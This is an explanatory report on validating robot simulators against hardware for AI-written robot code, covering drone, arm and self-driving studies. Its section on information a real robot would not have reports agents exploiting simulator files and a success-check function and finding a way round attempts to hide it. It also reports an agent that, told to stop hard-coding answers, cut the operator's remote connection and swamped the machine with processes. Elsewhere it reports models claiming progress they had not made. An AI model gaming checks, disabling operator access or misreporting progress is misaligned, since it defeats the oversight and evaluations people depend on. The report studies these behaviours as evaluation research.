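Most of these researchers also had the advantage of matched scenes, because they copied the actual room, table, objects and camera positions into the simulator. This is the right way to measure how much error the simulator itself adds. But a company that tests AI-written drone code usually doesn't know where someone will fly the drone, so its simulated scenes will also differ from the real ones in layout, lighting and obstacles. Even small defects in a copy can matter. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5% of the triangles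 in the surfaces of their scanned room, the SRCC fell by 23%.

The work by Kim and colleagues is an exception, since their simulated rooms were not copies of the places where RoboArena's laboratories ran their tests. Their correlation of 0.96 without matched scenes is encouraging, but it applies only to picking up objects. For opening and closing things such as drawers, the correlations were positive but much more uncertain, with fewer real trials.

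Uncertainty in the real scores has the opposite effect, tending to lower the correlation even if the simulator is perfect. In the comparison of three simulators, each policy had 45 real trials for each type of change, five on each of nine tasks. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points. If the policies' true success rates typically differed from their average by 10 points, a simulator that reproduced every true rate exactly would still have an expected correlation of only about 0.8 with the measured rates. Some of the lower figures in the table may therefore reflect the number of real trials as much as the quality of the simulators.

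### Applying these methods to written code

The formulas apply unchanged to written programs. The published correlations are harder to transfer, because written programs often depend less directly than learned policies on how the simulated images look. Errors in the simulated physics, such as letting robots slide along walls, can affect both programs and policies.

To find out whether a simulator ranks language models correctly, evaluators need a correlation in which each point is one model, with its simulated and real scores averaged over several programs that it wrote. Running 100 programs from each of two models gives precise scores but only two points, and two points that differ in both scores always have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. A correlation across 100 programs from one model would be useful for picking the best of those programs, but it wouldn't show that the simulator ranks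 different models correctly.

Paired evidence on written programs is scarcer. People wrote only some of Ligot and Birattari's 1,021 robot-swarm programs, which the original simulator ranked no better than chance.

Robot competitions may provide more paired tests. The Safe Robot Learning Competition and the BARN Challenge, a navigation contest, both combine simulated and physical rounds, and entrants can submit ordinary written controllers. But placings from the two rounds do not necessarily form a paired test. If teams change their code between rounds, the physical round tests a different program. The real course may also be harder or easier than the simulated one for reasons unrelated to the simulator's accuracy.

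Testing only the top simulated entrants on hardware lowers the expected correlation between simulated and real scores. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 across all entrants, and only the top quarter in simulation go on to the physical round. If the scores follow bell curves, the expected correlation among the finalists is only about 0.55. With four or five finalists, the physical ranking could easily be completely different from the simulated one. The simulated round might still have been very good at removing programs that would have crashed immediately, but to measure that, the organisers would have to run some of the rejected programs on hardware too.

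The same applies to tests of AI models. If a laboratory tries only its highest-scoring programs on a real drone, it will learn whether those programs work but not whether the simulator wrongly rejected others.

### Using a few real trials to correct many simulated ones

Paired trials can also improve the forecast itself. Badithela and colleagues combine a small number of real trials with a large number of simulated ones using a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

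estimated real success = average simulated success over all conditions + average of (real − simulated) over the paired conditions

Suppose a program succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated table layouts. An evaluator picks 20 of the layouts at random, sets them up on a real table and runs the program once on each. It succeeds in 12 of the 20 (60%), but in simulation it had succeeded in 17 of the same 20 (85%). The correction is 60 − 85 = −25 points, so the estimated real success rate across all 1,000 layouts is 80 − 25 = 55%.

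This estimate is lower than the 60% from the real trials alone because the 20 layouts were slightly easier than average, at least in simulation (85% against 80%). It uses the simulated trials to correct for an unlucky choice of real conditions, and the real trials to correct for the simulator's inflated scores. If the evaluator chooses the real conditions at random, even a badly wrong simulator doesn't bias the estimate, though it does make it less precise.

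How much precision the simulator adds depends on ρ, the correlation between the program's real and simulated results across conditions. The evaluator can multiply the simulated part by a weight, β:

estimate = real average + β × (simulated average over all conditions − simulated average over the paired ones)

Setting β to 1 gives the simple version above. If σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, and simulation is unlimited, the variance of the estimate from n paired trials is:

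(σ_R² − 2βρσ_Rσ_S + β²σ_S²) / n

This is smallest when β = ρσ_R/σ_S, where it equals σ_R²(1 − ρ²)/n. Real trials alone would have a variance of σ_R²/n. So n paired trials are worth about n/(1 − ρ²) ordinary ones. The table shows what 20 real trials are worth, with the simple version included for comparison. (That column assumes that real and simulated results vary by the same amount.)

| Correlation ρ | Value of 20 trials with the best weight | Value of 20 trials with β = 1 |
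|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 105 | 100 |

The benefit is small until the correlation is quite high. With the simple version, a correlation below 0.5 makes the estimate worse than ignoring the simulator would. The best weight avoids this, but the evaluator has to estimate it from the same few real trials, which adds some error.

This ρ compares one program's results from one condition to the next, while the SRCC compares different programs. A simulator could rank ten programs perfectly and still fail to predict which table layouts will cause any of them to fail. An evaluator therefore can't substitute a published SRCC of 0.9 for ρ and count 20 trials as 105.

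Badithela and colleagues tested the simple version on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. With 60 paired objects and a correlation of 0.72, adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. The method used just over 25% fewer hardware trials than hardware testing alone would have needed for an equally narrow interval. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20%.

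With the best weight, the formula would predict savings of ρ², or 52% and 35%. The researchers got about half to three-fifths of that, partly because they used a more cautious confidence interval that remains valid for small samples. They also simulated an alternative method that chooses the weight from the data, and found that its intervals could miss the true value more often than they should. In the case where the correlation was close to zero, none of their methods did better than real trials alone.

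Running more simulations can't overcome this limit. When the researchers increased the number of simulated trials to 50,000, their main method stopped improving after about 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real trials. Matching the simulated and real runs in each pair more closely does help. The researchers used the same random seed for the policy in both settings and replaced each single simulated run with the average of 20 runs from slightly different starting positions within a two-centimetre square. Both steps can raise the correlation without extra work on the robot.

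An evaluator of AI-written code could choose both the program and the test conditions at random. If 20 hardware trials are available, a model could write 20 programs, and each would run once on the robot and many times in simulation. The corrected result would estimate how often that model's code works on hardware, but not how reliable any one program is. Someone who intends to use a particular program would have to run all 20 trials on that program instead.

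## What AI-written code has done on real robots

Few researchers have scored the same language-model code in a simulator and then on a robot. The experiments that come closest involve too few programs to give a reliable correlation between the two scores. But they often show why a program failed on the robot, which helps explain why some simulated results matched what happened on the robot and others didn't.

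### A drone that followed a person but could not change rooms

In Project Pilot, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested whether AI models could write software that makes a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Such software could help with search and rescue or with spying on people. Andon Labs split the job into five sub-tasks and reproduced each one in software. These software versions became the benchmark Drone-Bench.

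| Sub-task | What the code has to do | Best software result of any model | Claude Fable 5's code on the real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn video of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles | About 47% of the baseline | Made errors in the map |
| Localize | Find the drone's position on the map from its camera view | Reached the baseline | Suffered from the map errors |
| Navigate | Plan a route between rooms and fly it | Reached the baseline | Could not fly between rooms |
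| Detect | Find the person in the video | Reached the baseline | Beat the baseline |
| Follow | Keep the person in view at a steady distance | Reached the baseline | Beat the baseline |

The Andon Labs staff who wrote the baseline with coding agents are AI experts but not full-time roboticists. Their five programs, joined together, completed the whole job on the real drone, so the baseline is tied more closely to real-world performance than most thresholds are. If a model matched the baseline on all five sub-tasks, Anthropic would infer that it could do the job at least as well as the Andon Labs team. No model has done so, so nobody has tested this inference yet.

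Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Newer models got further on every sub-task. Fable 5 did best, but its average result reached the baseline on only three sub-tasks. Across the benchmark, average results trail the best ones by about six months. Only Fable 5's code is reported to have flown the real drone, so the project can't show whether the benchmark ranked the 15 models correctly.

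The software scores did predict several things about that flight. Fable 5 was good at detecting and following in software, and on the real drone it followed a person more closely than the baseline did. It was bad at reconstruction in software, and its reconstruction also went wrong in the office, where the drone flew towards a wall that the code had marked as a doorway.

The results for localisation and navigation are harder to judge. Fable 5 reached the baseline on both in software, but the real drone couldn't get from one room to another. Anthropic attributes this to reconstruction errors that compounded in the later stages. If that is right, the failure doesn't show whether the navigation test was accurate, because even a perfect route planner will steer into a wall if the map shows a door there.

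Anthropic expects the whole job to become feasible once a model can do the reconstruction. Andon Labs could test that prediction without waiting for a better model by giving Fable 5's localisation and navigation code the good map that the baseline produced, then flying the drone again.

Anthropic published videos and descriptions of the flights but not the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The drone also flew slowly, in one office, with only a few people around.

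Peter Burke's *Robot Builds a Robot's Brain* (2025) describes a drone control station for which AI models wrote all the code. The station ran on the drone itself and worked both with a simulated drone and in a real flight. This shows that such code can work in the air, but not how often it would fail.

### How errors pass along a chain

Testing sub-tasks separately shows which part of a system is weak, but it can make the whole system look more reliable than it is. Suppose each of five stages works 90% of the time, and failures in one stage are independent of failures in the others. The whole chain then works in

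0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59% of attempts. For the whole chain to work 90% of the time, each stage would have to work about 98% of the time.

Small sim-to-real gaps in each stage compound into a large overall gap. If each stage's success rate in a five-stage chain falls from 90% in simulation to 85% on the robot, the whole chain's success rate falls 15 points, from 59% to 44%.

Real stages are rarely independent. The chain could work up to 90% of the time if all five stages fail on the same few difficult flights, but only 50% of the time if every failure happens on a different flight. The rate could fall below 50% if stages work less than 90% of the time on input from the stage before. In Project Pilot, one bad map spoiled two later stages.

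Evaluators can look for this problem before using hardware by running the whole chain in the simulator, with each program receiving the previous one's actual output. They can then compare the chain's score with the product of the programs' separate scores. If the chain does much worse, the programs are passing on errors that the separate tests don't measure.

### Three programmers and one robot arm

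Fu and colleagues compared simulation and hardware more directly, using a Franka robot arm. They tested a language model before and after further training in simulation, along with programs written by human experts. Each of the three had 100 simulated attempts and 25 real ones per task.

| Who wrote the code | Lifting, simulated | Lifting, real | Stacking, simulated | Stacking, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
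| Human experts | 93% | 92% | 73% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, further trained | 80% | 84% | 44% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, original | 25% | 24% | 4% | 12% |

For lifting a cube, all three simulated success rates were within four percentage points of the real ones. For stacking, all three were too low, by 8 to 32 points. The success rates ranked in the same order on both tasks, both in simulation and in reality, so simulation correctly predicted that the extra training would help a lot on the real arm.

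This ranking was fairly easy to get right because the original model failed most of the time. Comparing the human experts with the trained model was harder. On stacking, the experts led by 29 percentage points in simulation but by only 8 on the robot, where they succeeded 21 times out of 25 and the model 19 times. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the experts' clear advantage in simulation may not hold on the real robot.

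During training, Fu and colleagues gave the model's programs the exact positions of objects, with no sensor noise, because vision errors would sometimes have made a correct program fail and so discouraged the model from writing correct code. They then tested its programs with a real vision model, both in simulation and on the arm. For these tasks, at least, training without noise did not prevent the code from working on hardware. It probably helped that the programs used the same vision and motion tools in simulation and on the arm.

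The researchers also demonstrated their agent system on more complicated tasks with two kinds of real robot, such as searching under cups for a hidden object and picking out blocks to answer a maths problem. They did not score these demonstrations, so only lifting and stacking can be compared with simulation.

### Ten minutes of practice on the robot

*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested harder tasks than lifting a cube, which is a simple job with well-tested tools. The robot had to move four plates into a container, fold a towel in half, and show the barcodes of two objects to a scanner before putting them away. Code that an agent had developed only in simulation succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts on the real robot. Code from the paper's own method, which added five practice trials per task on the robot, succeeded in 26 of 30.

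In this method, the agent (Claude Fable 5.1 in the main experiments) builds a rough simulated copy of the workspace from a photograph. It invents tasks for itself in the simulation, looks for things its code can't do, and improves a shared toolbox of functions for seeing and moving. Four versions of this process run in parallel for 20 rounds each. When the robot has a job to do, the model writes a short program that uses the toolbox.

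The agent then gets its five trials on the physical robot, about ten minutes of robot time per task. After each trial, the system runs the same program in simulation. If the simulated robot doesn't fail the way the real one did, the agent corrects the simulator until the failures match. The agent then writes several possible fixes for the program, tries them in the corrected simulator, and picks one for the next real trial. A person puts the objects back between trials.

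For most of the study's comparisons, Hu and colleagues used a second, separately written simulator instead of a real robot. It had different physics, objects and rendering, and the agent couldn't read the simulator's code. The table pools 21 tasks in the second simulator, with 25 attempts each, and the three tasks on a real robot, with ten attempts each.

| How the agent developed its code | Success in the second simulator | Success on the robot |
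|---|---|---|
| Wrote it directly, without practice | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Practised only in the first simulator | 22% | 2 of 30 |
| Practised only in the five trials | 23% | 3 of 30 |
| Took written skills from the first simulator, then had five trials | 29% | 2 of 30 |
| Full SimEX method | 82% | 26 of 30 |

On these tasks, practising only in simulation or only on the robot barely helped, but doing both worked well. In simulation, the agent learned methods that were nearly right, such as pinching a plate by its rim because a gripper can't pick up a flat plate from above. The real trials then showed what was wrong with them. On the barcode tasks in the second simulator, the toolbox's success rate started near zero and rose sharply after one trial and one repair.

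This makes it harder to say what a simulated score should predict. With the same model and simulator, the relevant result is 2 out of 30 for someone who copies a program to a robot and runs it once, but 26 out of 30 for someone who has a robot, the same agent and a few minutes to work with them. An evaluator who tests only direct transfer would correctly conclude that the unmodified code rarely works, but could badly underestimate what the model can achieve with a little feedback.

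The study used one type of robot and one real task from each of three families. With 30 attempts, the true success rate for the full method could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written robot code only in simulation. Its coding agents repeatedly rewrite a whole folder of code, and the system tests each version in simulation and keeps the promising ones. After 200 rounds, the best version succeeded in 70% of 700 attempts on seven simulated tasks, with 90% of the starting conditions new to the agents. The researchers expect such code to work on real robots once it is connected to real vision and the constants that the agents fitted in simulation are retuned.

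That is plausible, but the retuning may matter a great deal. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, this kind of adjustment turned code that almost never worked into code that usually did. Nobody has yet run the RHO programs on a robot, so the 70% result applies only to simulated tasks.

### Agreement between simulators

The second simulator in the SimEX study was useful for identifying the best method, which was the clear winner both there and on the real robot. The other four methods succeeded between zero and three times in 30 real attempts. Differences that small are consistent with chance, so the simulator could not have been much of a guide to how those four compared.

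Developers sometimes judge a simulator's accuracy by comparing it with other simulators. For example, in a text-based simulator, a language model reads a robot program and predicts in words what will happen, which avoids the work of building a physics simulation. If its pass-or-fail results matched those of ordinary simulators on 97.5% of programs, that would be a good reason to use it in their place, but it would be very little evidence of how the programs perform on real robots.

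The text-based simulator and the ordinary simulators differ on only 2.5% of programs. If the ordinary simulators agree with the robot on 70% of programs, the text-based one must therefore agree with the robot on between 67.5% and 72.5%. If every ordinary simulator treats objects as perfectly rigid, a text-based simulator that copies this mistake will agree with them more often than one that corrects it.

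The 70% in this example can only come from a comparison with a real robot. A developer who has never made that comparison doesn't know whether the figure is 95% or 50%, and the 97.5% is equally compatible with both.

### Hidden hardware faults

A simulator can still show which changes to a robot would break a program. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SEAR*, a study of 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. They took programs that Claude Opus 5 had written for 40 household tasks with a simulated robot arm. The programs succeeded 96% of the time on the normal arm. They then introduced one hardware fault at a time, without changing the code or giving it any information about the fault.

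When faults were moderate, the code still succeeded 90% of the time on average under the seven kinds that did not change the main camera, and 9% of the time under the three that did. The table gives results from a separate set of runs that included more severe faults.

| Hidden fault | Moderate | Severe | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera shifted | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Arm moves in a slightly rotated direction | 96% | 95% | 90% |
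| Gripper pads worn or too large | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Movements too strong or too weak | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| Base of the arm moved | 93% | 79% | 61% |
| Table raised or lowered | 87% | 80% | 77% |
| Noise in the reported position of the hand | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| Main camera has a different lens | 13% | 9% | 7% |
| Main camera moved | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| Main camera turned | 7% | 7% | 8% |

The programs locate the object again before each move. If the arm goes slightly too far or in the wrong direction, the code measures where the object is relative to the hand and corrects the next movement. This corrects many errors in the arm but none in the main camera. The code uses a stored camera position to convert a point in the image into a position on the table. If somebody moves the camera, every position is wrong by a similar amount, and locating the object again repeats the error.

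In the sensor error model, the moved camera produces a bias. An evaluator who added random error to each camera reading would probably have found these programs fairly robust and missed their most serious weakness. But random error can do severe damage when it affects something the code can't easily check. Noise in the reported position of the hand was the most harmful of the seven faults that didn't affect the main camera. It cut success to 73% at the moderate level and to 4% at the highest, where the typical error was five centimetres.

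Opus 5 also trained neural networks on successful runs of its own programs. These networks responded differently to the main camera faults than the programs did, still succeeding 69% of the time. Someone who wants to know whether a camera fault matters therefore has to test it on the kind of controller they plan to use.

Despite these failures, Opus 5 seems able to deal with a moved camera if it can practise first. In another experiment, it could practise for an hour on an arm that already had a fault, without being told what the fault was. It then succeeded in 97% of attempts over 18 tasks. Five of those tasks had a camera fault, so it must have solved most of them.

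These repairs did not reliably help with other faults. When Wang and colleagues took a program repaired for one fault and ran it on an arm with a different fault, it scored up to ten points higher or lower than a program developed without any fault, depending on the model. A high score after practice therefore shows that an agent can adapt to a problem it has encountered, but not that the finished program will handle a new one.

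Code could in principle check the alignment of a robot's camera at startup. During Drone-Bench, Fable 5 estimated the tilt of the simulated drone's camera to within four degrees by following the grout lines between floor tiles. A robot arm that ran a similar check before each job might detect that its camera had moved. An agent has no reason to include such a check if the camera never moves in the simulator.

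Wang and colleagues show which faults the code can tolerate, but they do not claim that the faults they tested are the same size as those on real robots. Predicting real failures would also require knowing how often and how far cameras move.

### Information that a real robot would not have

A program sometimes does well in simulation because the agent that wrote it found information that no robot could provide. Wang and colleagues kept the final test conditions and scoring code out of the agents' reach. But the agents could still read the files that describe the objects in each simulation, and many did so unprompted.

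Opus 5 read the shapes of objects from these files in 64% of its runs on one set of tasks, 54% on another and 88% on the hardest set. The rules allowed this, and Wang and colleagues say it helped. On a physical robot, Opus 5 would have had to measure the objects or work out their shapes from camera images.

Programs could also call a simulator function that reports whether the task is complete, which the researchers had left available as a signal to stop. On the hardest set of tasks, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs used the result to decide when to stop or what to do next, compared with 5% of Opus 5's. A real robot has no such function, so the code would have to detect success using the robot's sensors. This could change the ranking of two models, because performance could drop more for the model that relies more on the function.

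Blocking these shortcuts is difficult. In one pilot, the researchers tried to hide the success check, but both models found another way to call it within a single session. In an early run, Elmaaroufi and colleagues told an agent to stop writing fixed answers for particular test attempts. The agent instead closed the operator's remote connection and started so many processes that the computer became unusable. Elmaaroufi and colleagues now keep agents in a separate environment that contains none of the scoring code.

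Injected noise does little to prevent this kind of cheating, because noise in the camera image doesn't affect a program that reads a mug's exact dimensions from a file. To measure how much the shortcut raises scores, an evaluator could run the same agents with and without access to the object files.

### Practice on a physical robot

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with two physical arms that shared a table. Three models wrote code to put a banana in a bowl, push a T-shaped block onto an outline, turn a cup upright, stack cubes and spell a word with lettered blocks. Each model started with no saved code and practised on the hardware for up to 12 hours per task. The results therefore measure how well the models learn on a real robot and, as the researchers point out, don't show how well code transfers from simulation.

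The model also had to put the objects back after each attempt. Except in the stacking task, practice ended early if the robot succeeded ten times in a row. After practice, the researchers froze the code, and an operator set up ten new scenes to test it. Partial successes earned half marks. The stacking score was the average height of the tallest tower, out of ten cubes.

| Task | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
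|---|---|---|---|
| Banana into bowl | 70% (streak) | 50% | 80% (streak) |
| Pushing the T | 100% (streak) | 60% | 40% |
| Turning a cup upright | 70% (streak) | 50% | 40% (streak) |
| Stacking cubes | 71% | 17% | 18% |
| Spelling a word | 40% (streak) | 30% | 0% |
| Average | 70.2% | 41.4% | 35.6% |

"Streak" marks the six cases in which practice ended after ten straight successes. Only one of these programs, Fable 5.1's for pushing the T, then passed all ten of the operator's scenes, so a streak usually didn't mean the program was reliable. Programs with a streak did do better, though, averaging 67%, compared with 38% for the other six outside the stacking task.

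Luck is part of the reason. Opus 5 made 105 scored attempts at the cup task and succeeded in 68 of them. A program that always had a 70% chance of success would have about a 60% chance of succeeding ten times in a row at some point in 105 attempts. Opus 5 kept changing its code, so its true chance of success would have been different, but a mediocre program can easily produce a streak in a long enough practice session.

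The practice scenes were also too easy, because the agents created them. Fable 5.1 scrambled the letters after each spelling attempt but never left a needed letter more than 48 centimetres from an arm, while two of the operator's scenes had a needed letter farther away. When Opus 5 practised pushing the T, the block started more than 90 degrees from its target angle in only 10 of 64 attempts, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes.

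In the cup task, Opus 5 knocked one cup off the table and continued with the other two. Its next 169 attempts, including the streak, all used this simpler scene. Simulated tests can have the same problem if agents choose their own practice conditions and evaluators treat the practice score as the final result. In both physical and simulated tests, someone other than the agent should choose the final conditions.

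Wang and colleagues then examined 116 failed or partly successful results, most of them from the frozen code. None of the scenes was physically impossible. In 87 cases, the program had stopped because of a limit or rule that the agent had written itself, often after a single bad result in practice. Fable 5.1, for instance, had set the arm's maximum reach at 49 centimetres. That was correct with the gripper pointing straight down, but tilting it 15 degrees would have extended the reach to 56 centimetres. Its code failed the two spelling scenes with a letter beyond the 49-centimetre limit.

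A simulator with crude physics could have exposed that mistake, because reproducing it takes only the right arm and a block 55 centimetres away. Other failures depended on details of the hardware. Opus 5's stacking code treated the arm's normal position error of about three millimetres as contact with the tower, so it released cubes too high and many fell. The experiment also wore through the rubber of some gripper pads. Forecasting these results in simulation would have required realistic physics and a wide range of starting scenes, and the scenes might have mattered more.

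The study includes both simulated and physical tasks, but it can't show whether simulation ranks models correctly because only Opus 5 attempted both. Opus 5 had the highest score on every set of simulated tasks and the lowest average on the real arms. This is not a rank reversal, because Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did not attempt the simulated tasks, and the models that Opus 5 beat in simulation never used the real arms. Each model also had only one practice run per task on hardware, so another run might have changed the order.

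### When the model stays in control

GPT-6 Astra did much better with live control, where it watched the robot and chose each command itself, than with frozen code. Its average rose from 41% to 88%, over five scenes per task. Fable 5.1 scored about the same either way, 70% with frozen code and 66% with live control. It therefore did better than GPT-6 Astra with frozen code but worse with live control.

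The difference came partly from correcting mistakes. GPT-6 Astra used a new camera image to notice and fix an error in at least 9 of its 25 live test attempts. Fable 5.1 wrote scripts for nearly all of its movements even when it could have chosen each one separately, so its live control was much like running a program. Live attempts took a median of 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes for frozen code.

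A similar difference appears in simulation. Elmaaroufi and colleagues note that Fu and colleagues' agent system succeeded in 68% of attempts when it could inspect the result and rewrite its code up to six times, but in 24% when it had only one try.

Live control also depends on speed. The models that Berman and colleagues tested were 200 to 400 times too slow to balance a legged robot in real time. A real robot under their control would fall over before receiving a second command. Their scores come from a paused simulator, so they estimate what the models could do if they were much faster.

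In their physical tests, the researchers avoided this problem by using a trained policy to make a four-legged Unitree Go2 walk, so the language model only had to choose its speed and direction. In one test, the robot started about eight metres from an overturned table marked with a blue X, facing away from it, and had to walk to within a metre of it. The most common failure was stopping too early, which had also happened in simulation. Older models often steered the robot past the table while reporting that it was getting closer.

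Every model failed to guide the robot around a loop of office corridors. Some failed to detect the opening to the next corridor, and others acted as if they had turned into it when they hadn't. Models had also done poorly in simulation on tasks that required keeping track of their location. Berman and colleagues say the real and simulated findings generally agree, but they ran too few real trials to compare success rates.

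The real building also caused failures of its own. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had a crosshair drawn on its camera image to help it steer. It saw a small bin to the left of the crosshair and concluded that the way was clear. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged the bin a couple of metres.

When Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot towards a reflection of the table in a glass door, the camera was working correctly and the image was clear. Adding noise to simulated images would not have produced this mistake. To reproduce it, the simulator would have needed a glass door in the right place and a renderer that draws reflections.

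## What driving research and regulation show about validating simulation

Makers of self-driving cars depend on simulation even more than evaluators of AI-written code do, because road tests alone would take too long. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the same calculation that shows how little a few perfect test flights can prove, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That would take a hundred cars almost 14 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, and any major change to the software would make the earlier miles weaker evidence that the cars are safe.

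Road tests also rarely produce the most dangerous situations, and staging them with real pedestrians would be unsafe. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes the usual alternative, scenario-based testing, in which engineers specify a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and a computer generates many specific versions of it to simulate. A carmaker that relies on these results must show that its simulator is credible, so driving has more paired tests and more formal rules about simulators than most of robotics.

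### One pedestrian crossing, in simulation and on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran tests from simulation on a real car, a Lincoln sedan using the open-source driving system Apollo. Apollo detects objects with neural networks and uses separate software to predict movements and plan a path, so it is built more like robot code that calls a vision tool than like a single learned policy.

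The researchers scanned a test track in California and built a detailed simulated copy of it. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation. They counted a run as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe.

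They then chose seven cases and ran each several times on the real track, with a motorised dummy as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulation was good at finding situations that were dangerous on the track. If all 23 runs were independent, chance would produce a split this clear less than 1% of the time. They weren't fully independent, though, since the eight runs in the top row repeat only two cases.

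A simulated pass is harder to interpret. Of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, one was unsafe, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 32%. Even a rate of one in 15 could matter a lot, because far more cases were safe in simulation than unsafe. If the rates in the table applied to all 1,294 cases, and each ran once on the track, about 16 of the unsafe runs would come from cases that failed in simulation and about 85 from cases that passed. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, because the researchers deliberately picked some safe cases that were close to unsafe ones. But it shows how a simulator can miss most unsafe runs even when most of the failures it predicts are real.

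The distances were less reliable than the verdicts. In one marginal case, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but on one track run the real car came within 1.94 metres. The track distances also varied a lot between runs of the same case, from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in one example. Part of this variation came from the test equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

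To separate such errors from the simulator's own, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the timings that had actually occurred. The real and simulated paths still differed by 0.9 to 1.4 metres on average, while the repeated simulations differed from one another by 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't model the slight slope of the road properly.

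Most of the unsafe runs had little to do with physics. The researchers attribute four of the six to planning, because Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The only collision happened after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. A simulator doesn't need to model tyres or lighting perfectly to reveal this kind of planning fault, which may be why unsafe cases carried over to the real world as often as they did.

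The track tests took about eight people a full day, half of it for setup, to complete around 25 runs. Even with only one car and one dummy in the scenario, each run took more than two and a half hours of staff time.

### The same disturbance in a virtual and a real camera

Fremont and colleagues added no artificial disturbances. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) tested such disturbances on a one-sixteenth-scale car and on a simulated copy of the car and its 11-metre track. Three types of neural network steered the car using camera images. As the car drove, the researchers altered these images with 19 effects, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. The car attempted one lap in simulation and one on the real track for each of the 285 combinations of network, effect and strength.

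The outcome was equally severe in both places for 58% of the combinations, worse on the real track for 27%, and worse in simulation for 15%. Agreement depended heavily on the type of effect. The table combines the results from all three networks.

| Effect on the camera images | Laps attempted in each setting | Laps without leaving the road, simulated | Laps without leaving the road, real |
|---|---|---|---|
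| Random noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Artificial weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |

Simulation predicted the effect of random noise well, but it predicted the effect of changes in brightness and colour badly. An evaluator who had checked the simulator only with random noise would have trusted it too much.

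The good result for noise is also narrower than it looks, because the researchers added the same artificial noise to the real camera's images. The result shows that the simulated car's response to this noise was a good guide to the real car's response, but not that real cameras produce noise like this.

Stocco and colleagues also tried adversarial images, in which a fixed pattern, calculated to push the steering one way, covers every frame. The simulated car did worse than the real one in 16 of 36 of these tests and never did better. The researchers think real images vary too much for such a precise pattern to work reliably. The simulator therefore understated the effect of some disturbances and overstated the effect of others, even with the same car on the same track.

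The researchers trained each network separately for the simulated and the real car, so some of the differences may come from the training and not from the simulator. Each combination also had only one lap in each setting, so chance must account for some of the disagreements.

The networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable in simulation and reality, but the cars' paths differed. The real car made sharper and more frequent corrections, possibly because its motors took time to respond and the simulated ones didn't. Comparing only the commands would have made the simulator look accurate.

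The researchers also found a way to choose which tests to repeat on the real car. They measured how uncertain the network had been about its steering in 86 successful simulated laps, 25 of which failed on the real track. Repeating only the half with the highest uncertainty would have caught 21 of those 25 failures. A written program has no built-in measure of uncertainty, but an evaluator could use a similar signal, such as how close the simulated robot came to failing.

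### Two simulators and one pedestrian detector

Without a real car, a developer can at least check whether two simulators agree. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compares two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by testing PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in both. The scene was kept as simple as possible, with a straight road and one pedestrian.

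In each simulator, a search algorithm looked for dangerous situations by adjusting the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, position and direction. It produced 400 collisions or near misses per simulator. The researchers called a case unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then reran every case in the other simulator.

| Where the search found the case | Unsafe cases found | Still unsafe in the other simulator |
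|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

How well the simulators agree therefore depends on which one is used first. Most of the unsafe PreScan cases that became safe did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, which means the simulators moved them differently. In another 45 cases the car and the pedestrian still came close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian.

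Some loss is expected, because searching a simulator for the worst cases favours cases that depend on that simulator's errors, just as tuning favours programs that depend on them. But this doesn't explain why the loss was so much larger in one direction, since the researchers searched both simulators in the same way.

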